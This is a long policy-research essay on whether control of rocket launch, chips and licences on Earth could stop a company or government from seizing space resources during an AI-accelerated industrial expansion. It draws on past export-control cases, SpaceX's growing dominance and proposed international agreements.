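In 1999 the United States began controlling exports of commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had acted after American companies gave unauthorised help to China's launch industry. According to Connectivity Business News, all foreign commercial satellites contained American components at the time, so the rules in effect barred them from Chinese rockets. Control over a few parts thus gave the United States a veto over a whole satellite and over who could launch it.

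European companies responded by replacing the controlled American parts in their satellites. According to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, the French company Alcatel Space was the first to market satellites without such parts, in 2002. China also began exporting satellites that it built and launched itself, starting with one for Nigeria in 2007.

The rules seem to have hurt American manufacturers. Their share of the world market fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05 according to CSIS, and from about 70% to under 30% by 2008 according to an article in Breaking Defense, though the two sets of figures probably measure different things. Over roughly the same period, The Space Review reports, Alcatel's share rose from around 10% to over 20%. But a slump in telecommunications cut orders everywhere in the early 2000s, so the American decline can't all be attributed to the rules.

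The United States eventually relaxed some of its export controls on satellites. In April 2012, a government report recommended easier rules for many satellites and components (Office of Space Commerce, *Report on Satellite Export Control Policy Reform*). The government adopted much of this in 2014 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The report also recommended keeping the ban on exports to China (LexBlog), and that ban remains.

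The European substitute satellites were less independent of American suppliers than their makers had advertised. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay a fine for exporting controlled parts without licences. Some of those parts had ended up in the satellites, and the French manufacturer dropped the product line. A supplier may still be able to block a product after nearly all of its parts have been replaced.

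### North Korea and the limits of a ban

The UN Security Council ordered North Korea to suspend its ballistic missile programme in 2006, and in 2009 demanded that it conduct no launches using ballistic missile technology, which covers satellite launches. After failures in 1998, 2009 and April 2012, North Korea reached orbit in December 2012, six years after the first ban. It reached orbit again in 2016, and in November 2023 it put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit.

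North Korea already had a missile industry, and its first space rocket was developed from the Soviet Scud missile. The Security Council was therefore trying to enforce a ban on a country that could make the essential parts itself, which is much harder than withholding something it needs. Enforcement also weakened as relations between the great powers worsened, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Even so, North Korea has launched only a few small satellites, and sanctions may be part of the reason.

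### What the refusals changed

The table counts time both from the refusal and from the start of the target's own programme. Several dates are debatable by a year or two.

| Case | What was denied, and by whom | What the target did | Years from refusal to substitute | Years from start of own programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1968 | Launches for commercial satellites, by the United States | Accepted the conditions, then built Ariane | 11 | 6 |
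| India, 1993 | Cryogenic engine technology, by Russia under American pressure | Bought finished engines, then built its own | 20 | 20 |
| South Korea, 1979 | Longer-range missiles and large solid-fuel rockets, by agreement with the United States | Used a Russian stage, then built a liquid-fuel rocket | 43 | 12 |
| Satellites for Chinese rockets, 1999 | American satellites and parts, by the United States | European firms replaced the parts, and China exported its own satellites | 3 to 8 | Unclear |
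| North Korea, 2006 | Missile technology and launches, by the UN Security Council | Kept launching | 6 | At least 14 |

A determined government has therefore needed roughly six to 20 years to build the rocket or engine it wanted. South Korea's 43 years reflect its alliance with the United States more than the difficulty of building rockets, since it spent much of that time not trying to build a satellite launcher.

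The effect of a refusal depended on what the target could do next. Refusal hastened Ariane because Europe had the money and skills and mainly lacked a reason to agree. It diverted South Korea to a different kind of rocket. It delayed India, perhaps by a decade if Japan is a fair guide, though some Indian scientists welcomed it at the time. Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* reports that they hoped it would revive rocket research they thought India had neglected. A partial refusal, with conditions attached or finished products still for sale, seems to give the target a reason to become independent and the time to do it.

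These cases are a biased sample, because people remember Ariane and India's engine for eventually working. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure, and South Africa gave up a satellite launcher at about the same time. Brazil's launcher, which foreign restrictions had also hampered, failed in 1997 and 1999, then exploded on the ground in 2003, killing 21 people. The government later cancelled it. If these three count as refusals that the target never overcame, the median wait rises from 11 years to more than 20. Domestic politics and accidents also helped to end these programmes, so the longer figure probably overstates the effect of denial.

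The cases are also biased in the other direction. Governments don't bother to refuse technology to countries that could never use it, so the targets tend to be countries already close to success. A refusal that fails at once because the buyer goes elsewhere leaves historians little to study. With so few cases, six to 20 years is a rough range and not a forecast.

### Catching up when AI does the research

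MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of progress in a decade. At that rate, a catch-up in rocketry that once took 20 years would take two if it required only research. But rocket engineers also have to build factories, prepare launch sites, test engines and fly prototypes, and faster thinking shortens these steps much less.

Suppose that a share q of the original time T went on physical work, that AI makes research s times as fast, and that physical work becomes p times as fast. The new catch-up time is then

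T × ((1 − q)/s + q/p)

The table applies this to a 20-year programme with research ten times as fast.

| Share of time spent on physical work | Physical work no faster | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 25% | 6.5 years | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 75% | 15.5 years | 8 years | 3.5 years |

The formula treats research and physical work as separate stages, though in practice they overlap. It still shows that the speed of physical work soon matters more than the speed of research. Speeding up research a hundredfold instead of tenfold would shorten the 11-year case only to 10.1 years.

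Physical work probably takes up a large share of a rocket programme's time, though nobody has measured it. Ariane's designers stuck to familiar technology, so much of their six and a half years must have gone on engineering, building and testing. If that work took three quarters of the time and research took the rest, doing the research ten times faster would have saved only about a year and a half. India's engineers needed almost four years to get from a failed flight to a successful one. AI might have found the fault in days, but the engineers would still have had to build and test new hardware.

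Newer projects suggest how quickly the physical steps can be done. Forethought notes that Tesla completed its Shanghai factory in 168 working days, about a third of the usual time for a car plant. SpaceX expects to need about three years for its Louisiana launch site. Starship made its first full test flight in April 2023 and entered orbit in September 2026, although SpaceX had deliberately kept earlier flights just short of orbit. A rich country could build the factory and launch site while developing the rocket, so about three years seems a reasonable lower limit for the physical steps until robots do most of the building.

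*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons why the limit might fall. AI could put enormous effort into designing each experiment and learning from it, so a programme might need fewer test flights. Robots could then speed up construction. But according to the paper, this speed-up would probably start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. A country that began catching up early in the period would therefore benefit from faster research before it benefited from faster construction.

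### The case for a long window and for a short one

The best argument for a long window is that the countries targeted by past controls were trying to match technology much easier to build than Starship. India spent 20 years on an engine of a type that others had flown since the 1960s. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in December 2015, and Blue Origin and China took about ten years to recover theirs, even though everybody could watch SpaceX do it. The leader also keeps improving. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* finds that the American advantage in launch comes from maintaining key inputs, and warns that cuts would help China to catch up. If the leader also has better AI and refuses to share it, its research will accelerate while its rival's may not.

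Launch controls may work only for a short time, because the likely targets already have much of the technology they need. China can already reach orbit, and its planned Long March 9 might fly only four to seven years after Starship first reached orbit. If half of the remaining work is physical and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, that gap shrinks to between two and four years. If existing rockets can deliver a seed factory, launch has never been a chokepoint against China.

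The second argument is stronger when the target is a major power, and the first is stronger when it is a company or a small state. A fair guess is that a capable country with a modest start would need five to 15 years to build a rival to Starship without much help from AI. If AI did most of the research, three to six years seems more likely, and China would be at the low end of that range or below it. These estimates are guesses, and they depend mostly on how fast the country can build and test hardware.

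A window of two or three years may also be too short to use. The United States took about two and a half years to stop the Indian engine deal, from the signing of the contract to Russia's retreat, even though it knew about the deal and had strong leverage over Russia. It took 15 years to correct its satellite export rules. AI may speed up a rival's engineers but do little to speed up the officials who have to agree on a refusal. If those officials took two and a half years to decide, an industry that doubled every year would grow more than fivefold in that time.

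### Two ways for the window to close

The control window closes when another supply becomes available on Earth or industry in space becomes self-sufficient, whichever happens first, so delaying only the later event doesn't extend the window. Suppose a rival rocket is six years away and an industry in space will need launches from Earth for another 15 years. The control window for launch is then six years. Delaying the rival rocket until year 12 would double the window, but delaying self-sufficiency until year 25 would not extend it. If AI brought self-sufficiency forward to year four, the window would be four years, however well the holder guarded its rockets.

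An off-world industry can't keep growing if it lacks even one essential input, so control from Earth can last as long as any one of those inputs can still be withheld. Control over chips might outlast control over rockets, because China can already launch its own cargo but still struggles to make the best chips, and chips are likely to be among the last things an off-world industry learns to make. Stockpiles and cruder substitutes could shorten that control.

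The two dates also affect each other. A new launch supplier can deliver the machines that an off-world industry needs to become independent, so losing control of launch on Earth brings forward self-sufficiency in space. But slower launches would give the target a stronger reason to make more of its equipment from local material.

Controls can keep working after a new supplier appears if that supplier agrees to refuse the same customers. The Missile Technology Control Regime has lasted for 39 years partly because it has admitted countries that learned to make rockets, including Russia in 1995 and South Korea in 2001. India joined in June 2016, as the Deccan Chronicle notes, 24 years after the United States used the regime's rules to punish India's space agency.

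## When the holder of a chokepoint is the likely seizer

A chokepoint restrains a seizure only if someone other than the would-be seizer holds it. American chip controls slowed China because China wanted chips that American and allied companies made. A launch company that wants to put its own factory on the Moon can use its own rockets, so no launch supplier can refuse it. This is a serious gap in the case for control from Earth, since whoever has the most rockets, chips and capable AI is also best placed to attempt a seizure.

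### Three possible seizers

An attempt to seize space resources could come from the world's leading launch company, that company's home government, or a rich country with good AI but no rockets. The table lists who could still refuse to supply each of them.

| Input | Leading launch company | Its home government | Country without rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Nobody | The company, until the government takes it over | Launch providers, if all of them refuse |
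| Licences and launch sites | The home government | Courts and legislators at home | The governments that license the providers |
| AI chips | Chip companies and their governments | Foreign manufacturers and toolmakers | Chip companies and their governments |
| Money | Investors, customers and foreign regulators | Legislators and lenders | Lenders and trading partners |

The strongest check on a leading launch company is its own government, which can refuse it licences and, if necessary, occupy its launch pads. Foreign governments could also reduce its income by banning its services on their territory. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, reports that the company offered its Starlink internet service in 164 countries, territories and other markets by March 2026, and that satellite communications brought in 61% of its revenue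 in 2025. But lost sales might take years to stop a rich company, and the home government might prefer to share the gains from a seizure rather than prevent it.

If the home government is the seizer, most of the remaining chokepoint holders are abroad. The United States would need processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and perhaps solar panels from China. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so they would find it very hard to refuse. China could refuse more easily, but it supplies fewer of the essential inputs. If the seizer were the Chinese government, it would already own the main launch contractor. The United States and its allies already withhold their best chips and chipmaking tools from China, so they would have little left to refuse.

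Every kind of control works against a country without rockets, provided the suppliers act together, since a single willing seller could defeat the controls. But countries without rockets are also the least likely to seize much of the solar system, so control from Earth works best against the countries that pose the least danger.

### SpaceX since its merger with xAI

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok AI models and owns the social network X. One company now has the leading launch business, the largest satellite network and a major AI developer. At the end of March its roughly 9,600 Starlink satellites made up about three quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX also supplies computing power to Anthropic, a leading competitor in AI development, under a contract worth $1.25 billion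 a month.

SpaceX told investors that it expects to start deploying AI satellites as early as 2028, and that there could eventually be millions of them. It also wants a presence on the Moon that would let it add terawatts of computing capacity each year. A memo by Elon Musk, quoted in Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026), describes lunar factories and a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that would throw satellites into deep space without rockets. Musk thinks this could deploy 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". Fortune (2026) also quotes him on "self-growing bases on the Moon".

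A thousand terawatts is roughly 50 times the power people use today, but if SpaceX added that much capacity every year, it would need almost four billion years to capture 1% of the Sun's power. If it doubled its annual additions every year, it would need about 32 years. The stated goal therefore only makes sense if the industry grows exponentially for decades, as a seed factory is supposed to.

None of this shows that SpaceX intends a seizure. A company can want to build a great deal in space without wanting to keep others out, and nobody has built any of the lunar machinery. Musk also wrote the memo a few months before SpaceX sold shares to the public, and one observer told Cosmic Log that the million-satellite figure was probably convenient for publicity. The Bulwark (2026), which argues for nationalising the company, sees Musk as an added danger but holds that the security risks would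 exist whoever was in charge. This is the right way to see the holder problem, because a company's owners and aims can change after it has become too powerful to restrain.

SpaceX currently has few internal checks on Musk, who held 85.1% of the votes before the share sale. Holders of a special class of shares get ten votes per share and elect most of the board, so ordinary shareholders can't overrule whoever holds a majority of that class.

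SpaceX also hopes to depend less on outside suppliers. Its prospectus describes Terafab, a chipmaking project with Tesla and Intel that aims eventually to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. The partners have not agreed on a timetable, and a new factory would still need lithography machines from ASML. But if the project succeeded, Nvidia and TSMC could no longer stop SpaceX by refusing to sell it chips.

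### What Washington can still do

The US government can refuse SpaceX launch licences, cancel its contracts, investigate it and fund its competitors. But using most of these powers would also hurt the government, because it depends on SpaceX. Novelly (2026) reports in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* that SpaceX made nearly 94% of American orbital launches in 2025 and about 90% so far in 2026, and that the government will probably have no replacement for critical missions for years. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger national security launches and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station.

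The government and SpaceX have both threatened to use this dependence. In 2025 President Trump threatened to cut SpaceX's contracts, and Musk threatened to retire Dragon, the capsule that takes American astronauts to the station, but neither did so. In November 2026, after Democrats won control of Congress and promised investigations, Musk wrote that SpaceX would happily cancel any contract the government didn't want.

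The government's spending gives it less influence over SpaceX than it might seem. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* puts the government's share of SpaceX's revenue at a fifth, which would have been about $3.7 billion in 2025. The Anthropic contract would be worth $15 billion over a full year, about four times as much. SpaceX has warned investors that it might prioritize its own plans for computing in orbit over new government work. The government's power to refuse a licence doesn't depend on how much it buys, so it is likely to last longer than its power to withhold payment.

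A dispute over Ukraine in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell who controls an input. Ukrainian forces use Starlink and also Starshield, SpaceX's secure network for government users. On 16 October, Banco and Slattery (2026) cited sources who traced an order to limit Starshield to the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A week later, officials and their allies were still giving conflicting explanations (PBS News, *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access*, 2026). Then Musk took responsibility for slowing Starlink (PBS News, *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if they concern different restrictions. Still, for about a week the public could not tell whether a company or a government had limited a service an army was using in battle.

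The restrictions may also weaken the chokepoint. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* that American allies who pay for the service have complained. If they switch to other suppliers, as satellite makers did after the United States restricted its satellite parts, the next refusal will have less effect.

### How far the East India Companies are a guide

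In their paper, Marcuzzi and Terzi explain why a government might fail to restrain a company like SpaceX even if it has the legal power to do so. They use the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational power, the ability to make others do what they would rather not do, and structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which everyone else has to act. Strange identified four sources of structural power: security, production, finance and knowledge. They argue that SpaceX is strong in all four, because it carries military satellites, controls most access to orbit, attracts enormous investment and learns from every flight.

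Rivalry between countries makes SpaceX's power harder to limit. The United States wants to stay ahead of China in space, and restraining SpaceX might slow the country down, so Washington has a reason to leave the company alone. The company then grows, and the government becomes more dependent on it.

Marcuzzi and Terzi find the same pattern in the East India Companies of the 17th and 18th centuries, which gained from European rivalries and became entangled with the politicians who were supposed to supervise them. A 1693 inquiry found that the English East India Company had bribed members of Parliament. Nearly a quarter of members held the company's stock when Parliament rejected a Crown takeover. In 1783 a bill to replace the company's management failed in the House of Lords, and the government that had proposed it fell.

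The comparison is most convincing on the government's dependence on the company. Distance made the English company's agents in India hard to supervise, but Parliament could have summoned or arrested its directors in London at any time. Parliament hesitated to act against them because the company had become important to public finances and to many politicians' own wealth. Similarly, SpaceX's launch pads and bank accounts are within Washington's reach, but that doesn't guarantee that Washington will act.

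In other ways SpaceX is much weaker than those companies were. The English company had its own army and collected taxes from millions of people, while SpaceX has no army and no power to tax. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer, but they think this changes what companies do there more than how they gain power. The chartered companies also had exclusive rights by law, whereas a competitor with a good enough rocket could take SpaceX's customers with no permission beyond a launch licence.

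Marcuzzi and Terzi also claim that reform usually comes only after a crisis. In 1773, a year after a banking crisis, Parliament put a government-appointed Governor-General in charge of the English company's Indian territories. The British government took direct control of the territories in 1858, and the Dutch company was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795. These examples support the claim, but they are few, and historians are likely to call any event that leads to a major reform a crisis. But the English company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, when its charter came up for renewal. They describe renewals as regular opportunities for the state to demand concessions. A licence that expires on a fixed date might therefore prompt some reforms that would otherwise wait for a disaster.

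If the pattern holds, it is more worrying for a seizure than for an ordinary monopoly. The British government had 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to correct its mistakes. If a government waited for a crisis in space, the crisis might be a company's lunar industry becoming self-sufficient, and licences and contracts would then have little effect on the company.

### Rights to orbits and radio frequencies

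An early entrant can also make space less useful to others. Satellites that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other, so governments register them with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Prasad explains in *Orbital Entrenchment* that the ITU gives priority to whoever files first. Later operators must avoid interfering with earlier ones, whose rights last as long as they keep replacing their satellites.

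This rule can push newcomers into worse frequencies. Even Amazon, which filed after SpaceX, has had to plan for a higher band, where rain weakens signals more and equipment is more expensive. Companies can also reserve places for satellites they may never build. E-Space filed through France and Rwanda for about 450,000 satellites and has launched none of them. The ITU has since required operators to deploy their satellites by set deadlines, but Prasad notes that these deadlines don't apply to the earlier filings.

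Physical space in low orbit is limited too, though estimates of the limit vary widely. Prasad cites figures of about 100,000 satellites under current practices, 175,000 with realistic safety margins, and 12 million if almost no satellites fail and operators quickly remove debris. The million satellites in SpaceX's application would far exceed the two lower estimates. Newcomers also need more skill to operate in a crowded orbit. Starlink satellites made 144,404 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to May 2025, or about one every two minutes.

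This advantage could help a seizer indirectly. An incumbent could earn money from the best orbits and frequencies, including the sunlit orbits that suit data centres, and spend it on industry further out. But the incumbent couldn't stop a rival from flying to the Moon, because a passing rocket needs no permanent place in low orbit. The incumbent would also lose its advantage if it could no longer launch replacement satellites, so a government that controls launches can eventually reopen the orbits.

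Prasad suggests charging rent for orbits and limiting rights to perhaps 15 or 20 years, after which others could compete for them. Both would make it harder for a company to keep the best orbits forever. But powerful governments would have to accept limits on their own companies, and a 15-year term could easily outlast the control window.

### Debris as a barrier to leaving Earth

Fin Moorhouse's research note for Forethought examines whether debris could completely block rockets from leaving Earth. It estimates the expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket as nσvT, where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-sectional area, v is its speed relative to the fragments, and T is the time it spends among them. The current estimate is about one fatal collision in two million launches. The rate is so low mainly because a departing rocket crosses the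 crowded region in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

Collisions create fragments that cause further collisions. If this process runs away, which is called Kessler syndrome, debris would keep increasing for some time even without new launches. Moorhouse thinks this would probably happen within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators often ignored the rules and nobody developed much better ways to avoid or remove debris. In a very pessimistic case, space becomes 500,000 times as dangerous as today. A rocket would then suffer 0.25 fatal collisions on average, so its chance of getting through would be e^(−0.25), or about 78%. One successful launch would take about 1.28 attempts on average, which would be expensive but far from prohibitive.

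Satellites would do much worse. In the same case, a typical satellite would face fatal collisions at a rate of about 100 a year, so it would survive for less than four days. Naturally growing debris could therefore ruin low Earth orbit without trapping anyone on Earth.

These are rough estimates from a simple model that spreads debris evenly through low orbit. Moorhouse warns that launches without better shielding would become unworkable at debris levels not far above the pessimistic case, and that failed launches would add more debris. But the model also leaves out clean-up and better shielding, both of which would help.

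Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about someone creating debris on purpose to protect a head start, but thinks this would be very hard. Others would probably see the preparations, could attack the launch sites, and might send their own spacecraft before debris blocked the route. An actor strong enough to overcome this resistance could probably dominate Earth directly. In a LessWrong comment about the Forethought research, Moorhouse wrote that a first mover would be more likely to make catching up expensive than to prevent it.

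An actor's incentives would also change once its industry no longer needed Earth. Today the owner of a large satellite network would lose more from debris in Earth orbit than almost anyone, but it would lose much less if most of its wealth were on the Moon.

Inspecting cargo for large amounts of debris would interfere little with legitimate launches, since nobody has a good reason to carry it. But launch companies now do much of the inspecting themselves, which offers no protection if the company is hiding its cargo. The inspectors would have to be independent of both the company and its government.

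### Dividing control among more holders

Most proposed remedies would give more people the power to refuse, but their effect depends heavily on how that power is shared. Competing launch companies are substitutes for one another, so they can block a project only if all of them refuse. The suppliers of different essential inputs, such as launch and chips, each have a veto. Suppose each holder would refuse a dangerous project half the time, independently of the others.

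| Number of holders | Chance of stopping the project if all must refuse | Chance of stopping it if any one can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

Real holders aren't independent, because companies in one country answer to the same government and allies often act together. The table still shows why it would be safest to keep launch, chips and AI in separate hands, since mergers between their holders remove vetoes. Vetoes also have drawbacks, because each holder could block harmless projects or demand payment for its consent.

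More launch providers would make it harder for one company to shut out everyone else, but also harder for governments to deny launch to anyone. They would guard against a seizure mainly by competing, because none of them could stop another from using its own rockets. A provider's nationality also matters. A strong Blue Origin would limit SpaceX's power but not the US government's, because the government licenses both companies. A strong Chinese provider would limit the US government's power, but it could also sell launches to customers the United States had refused. The spaceports that Leicht wants other democracies to build would involve the same trade-off.

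Creating a real competitor to SpaceX would be expensive. In November the Defense Department agreed to a conditional $150 million loan for Rocket Lab, an amount equal to about 5% of what SpaceX spent on developing Starship in 2025 alone. NASA supported competition for years, but SpaceX still carried 94% of the mass launched by American rockets in 2025. Governments would probably have to keep buying more expensive launches from a second company for many years.

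Public ownership would change who holds the chokepoint. *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized* (Meyerson, 2026) blames the problem on the government contracting out work it used to do itself. *Nationalize SpaceX* (Galloway, 2026) treats nationalisation as a range of options, beginning with regulation of the kind already applied to private electricity companies. Marcuzzi and Terzi prefer a minority stake and a government representative on the board, noting that the US government has already bought a stake in Intel.

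A small government stake in SpaceX would bring little influence without special rights, because Musk controls so many of the votes. It would also give the government a financial reason to want the company to dominate, much as members of Parliament had when they owned East India stock. Full nationalisation would give the government far more control, but the government would then both own the rockets and license them. That would be an improvement only if the company were more likely than the government to attempt a seizure.

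Marcuzzi and Terzi look for measures that reduce a government's dependence on its leading company without making the company less competitive. Such measures are easier to pass, but they would preserve the company's lead. Preventing a seizure might require limiting that lead, and rivalry with China makes this politically much harder.

Dividing the power to license launches would partly address this problem. A company planning a large project beyond Earth might, for example, have to persuade a safety regulator, a security agency and an independent commission separately. Honest companies would face longer delays, and a president who could dismiss the officials might still get the decision he wanted. The government's own missions could also be exempt, as they already are from FAA licensing. Only someone the government couldn't dismiss or overrule could effectively veto those missions, most plausibly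 another country that supplied something it needed.

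## Agreements that could use the chokepoints

A government planning a seizure could overrule its own regulators, so the firmest limits on it would be promises to other countries that could punish it for breaking them. The table compares five designs for using the chokepoints, beginning with one that needs no treaty. All five mainly concern cargo going to the Moon or beyond, because limits on everything launched would fall mostly on communications satellites.

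| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licence conditions | What each company may send and what its equipment may do | The company's own government | Fines, arrests or no further launches | Launch licences |
| Matched launch quotas | Tonnes that each country sends in a year | Each country, with its own radars and satellites | The others stop keeping to their quotas | Heavy launch |
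| Declaration and inspection of cargo | Undeclared or forbidden equipment | International inspectors | Inspectors stop the launch, or suppliers cut off a country that evades them | Launch sites |
| Jointly owned launch body | All cargo, which only the body may carry | Member countries, through their staff and votes | The offender loses transport and its investment | Heavy launch |
| Chip tracking | AI chips that each owner has off-world | Chipmakers, customs officials and inspectors | Suppliers refuse more chips, or officials shut them down remotely | AI chips |

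### Licence conditions and matched quotas

A government could introduce licence conditions quickly. The FAA (2026) already licenses launches partly to protect national security, so it could plausibly require any company that lands more than 100 tonnes on the Moon to report how much of its equipment it can make there, and to accept a limit on further cargo. An FAA launch licence lasts five years at most, so the company would have to apply for another. But the government could waive these conditions, and they wouldn't bind its own missions. If Washington and Beijing adopted the same conditions and exchanged the companies' reports, each would be more likely to notice if the other relaxed them.

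Under matched quotas, each country would limit the tonnage it sent to the Moon or beyond as long as the others did the same. Large countries can already track launches, although their estimates of mass might be wrong by 10% or so.

Choosing the quotas would be harder. SpaceX carried 8.5 times as much to orbit in 2025 as China's main contractor did. Equal quotas would therefore restrict the United States far more than China, while quotas in proportion to today's launches would preserve the American lead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took the proportional approach, limiting the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and was free of the limits two years later.

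The United States has negotiated launch quotas before, to protect its launch companies from cheap competition. In 1989 China agreed to launch no more than nine communications satellites for foreign customers by the end of 1994, and Russia accepted a similar limit in 1993. Both had reason to comply, because most satellites on the market contained American parts and couldn't reach their launch sites without an American export licence. A quota on lunar cargo would need a similar penalty, because a country with far more rockets would lose little by cheating if the only consequence were that the other side could exceed its own quota.

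### Inspectors at the launch site

In March 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate to make sure nobody put weapons in space. Before each launch, countries would have told it the date, rocket, orbit and general nature of the cargo. The inspectorate would have permanently stationed inspectors at every launch site to examine each object before it flew. The United States, which was developing space-based missile defences at the time, did not take up the proposal.

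Permanent inspection was practical, however. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors worked for 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors worked at a plant in Utah for the same period. The Americans could X-ray large containers leaving the Votkinsk factory.

Inspectors would find a seed factory harder to identify, because an excavator or a furnace might belong to a research base. But they could weigh the cargo, count its AI chips and compare both with the owner's declaration. If someone declared a small research base and packed 3,000 AI chips, the inspectors would have good reason to hold the launch. They would also need to check cargo that waits in low orbit, because a ship could refuel there and leave for the Moon months later. Governments would probably refuse to open their spy satellites to inspection, so an agreement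 could exempt anything that stays in Earth orbit, provided others could track it well enough to confirm that it stayed.

Existing agreements are much weaker. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding 2002 agreement to notify each other of missile and space launches. A notice includes the type of rocket, launch area, planned direction and time window, but not the cargo. China has not joined. Adding the cargo's mass and destination to the notices would be an easy first step, and other countries could partly check those details with radar.

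Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty already gives its parties some right to inspect each other's bases and equipment on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but this right is of little use to a country that can't get there.

### A jointly owned launch body

The satellite network Intelsat is the best precedent for joint ownership. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. Its company COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other founders signed up. The United States still chose a joint project because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that AT&T would build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

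The interim agreements that the founders signed in 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision required the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the United States could then proceed without Europe if the other three countries all agreed.

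A launch body could use similar rules. It might buy flights from SpaceX and other companies, hold the only right to carry cargo to the Moon or beyond, and require votes from several countries before it accepted a large industrial project. Members would have to give up sending such cargo themselves. The host government could still seize the rockets, so the body would be safer with pads and spare vehicles in more than one country.

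Intelsat also shows that a leader may keep a promise to share power. The United States obtained favourable terms quickly by agreeing to renegotiate them later, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40%. However, the United States had much less to lose than the leader in a race for the solar system would. It also needed other countries' consent to put ground stations on their soil, whereas a country can build on the Moon without using anyone else's territory.

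The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up a small rival network in 1971. A launch body without China would have a much stronger rival, and other countries might see the body as one bloc's attempt to take the Moon. If China joined, it would probably want a veto, and the body might then approve very little.

### Tracking chips off-world

Chip tracking could still work after launch stops being a chokepoint. Chipmakers would record who bought each AI chip, and inspectors would record which chips left Earth. Each owner would have an allowance for chips off Earth, and owners who exceeded it could not buy more chips. Governments would have to count a launch as a transfer of the chips, which American export rules do not automatically do.

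*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and have a jointly trusted facility check the results without exposing secrets. For chips in space, engineers would have to install such hardware before launch, and inspectors could not easily check later whether the owner had tampered with it.

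Chip tracking may also work less well for space than for AI. Plan A, a proposal for an AI agreement between the United States and China, estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% is about 300,000. A lunar factory that needed 1,000 working chips for 20 years could manage with 2,800, or less than 1% of the missing ones. Tracking that is good enough to prevent a huge secret training run might therefore miss a stock large enough to start a seizure. Inspectors at the launch site would have a second chance to find it.

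### Temporary limits and triggers

MacAskill wants to delay large-scale extraction and settlement until people have had time to decide how to share space. *How to make the future better* suggests several restrictions, including caps on resource use and a requirement for multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses resources. Different rules could cover objects sent into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, and resources around other stars.

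These limits could be temporary. MacAskill proposes that major new laws lapse unless lawmakers reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years, and cites Intelsat's interim agreements as evidence that a time limit can make countries more willing to join. But 20 years might be far too long. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, a 20-year rule would have to suit two centuries of new technology. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation, which would bring the review forward if AI progress sped up.

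A temporary limit could also help the leader if it restricted only lunar cargo. The leader could spend the 20 years building rockets and stockpiling equipment on Earth, then send everything when the limit expired. The limit should therefore renew by default, or the agreement should also cover these preparations.

MacAskill also suggests limits that take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing research. This might make an agreement easier to sign, because a government that believes such an explosion will never happen would think it was giving up nothing. But governments would need to define the trigger in measurable terms, and whoever was in the lead would have a strong reason to deny that it had been met.

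The other trigger is a space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. This is easier to measure but a poor indicator of a seizure. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1% is about $1.2 trillion. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* cites a forecast that the space industry could be worth $1.4 trillion by 2030, mostly from activities such as satellite communications. By contrast, a seed factory that sold nothing would add almost nothing to the total while it copied itself. A better trigger might be a certain tonnage of industrial equipment on the Moon, or the first factory that can make most of its own replacement parts.

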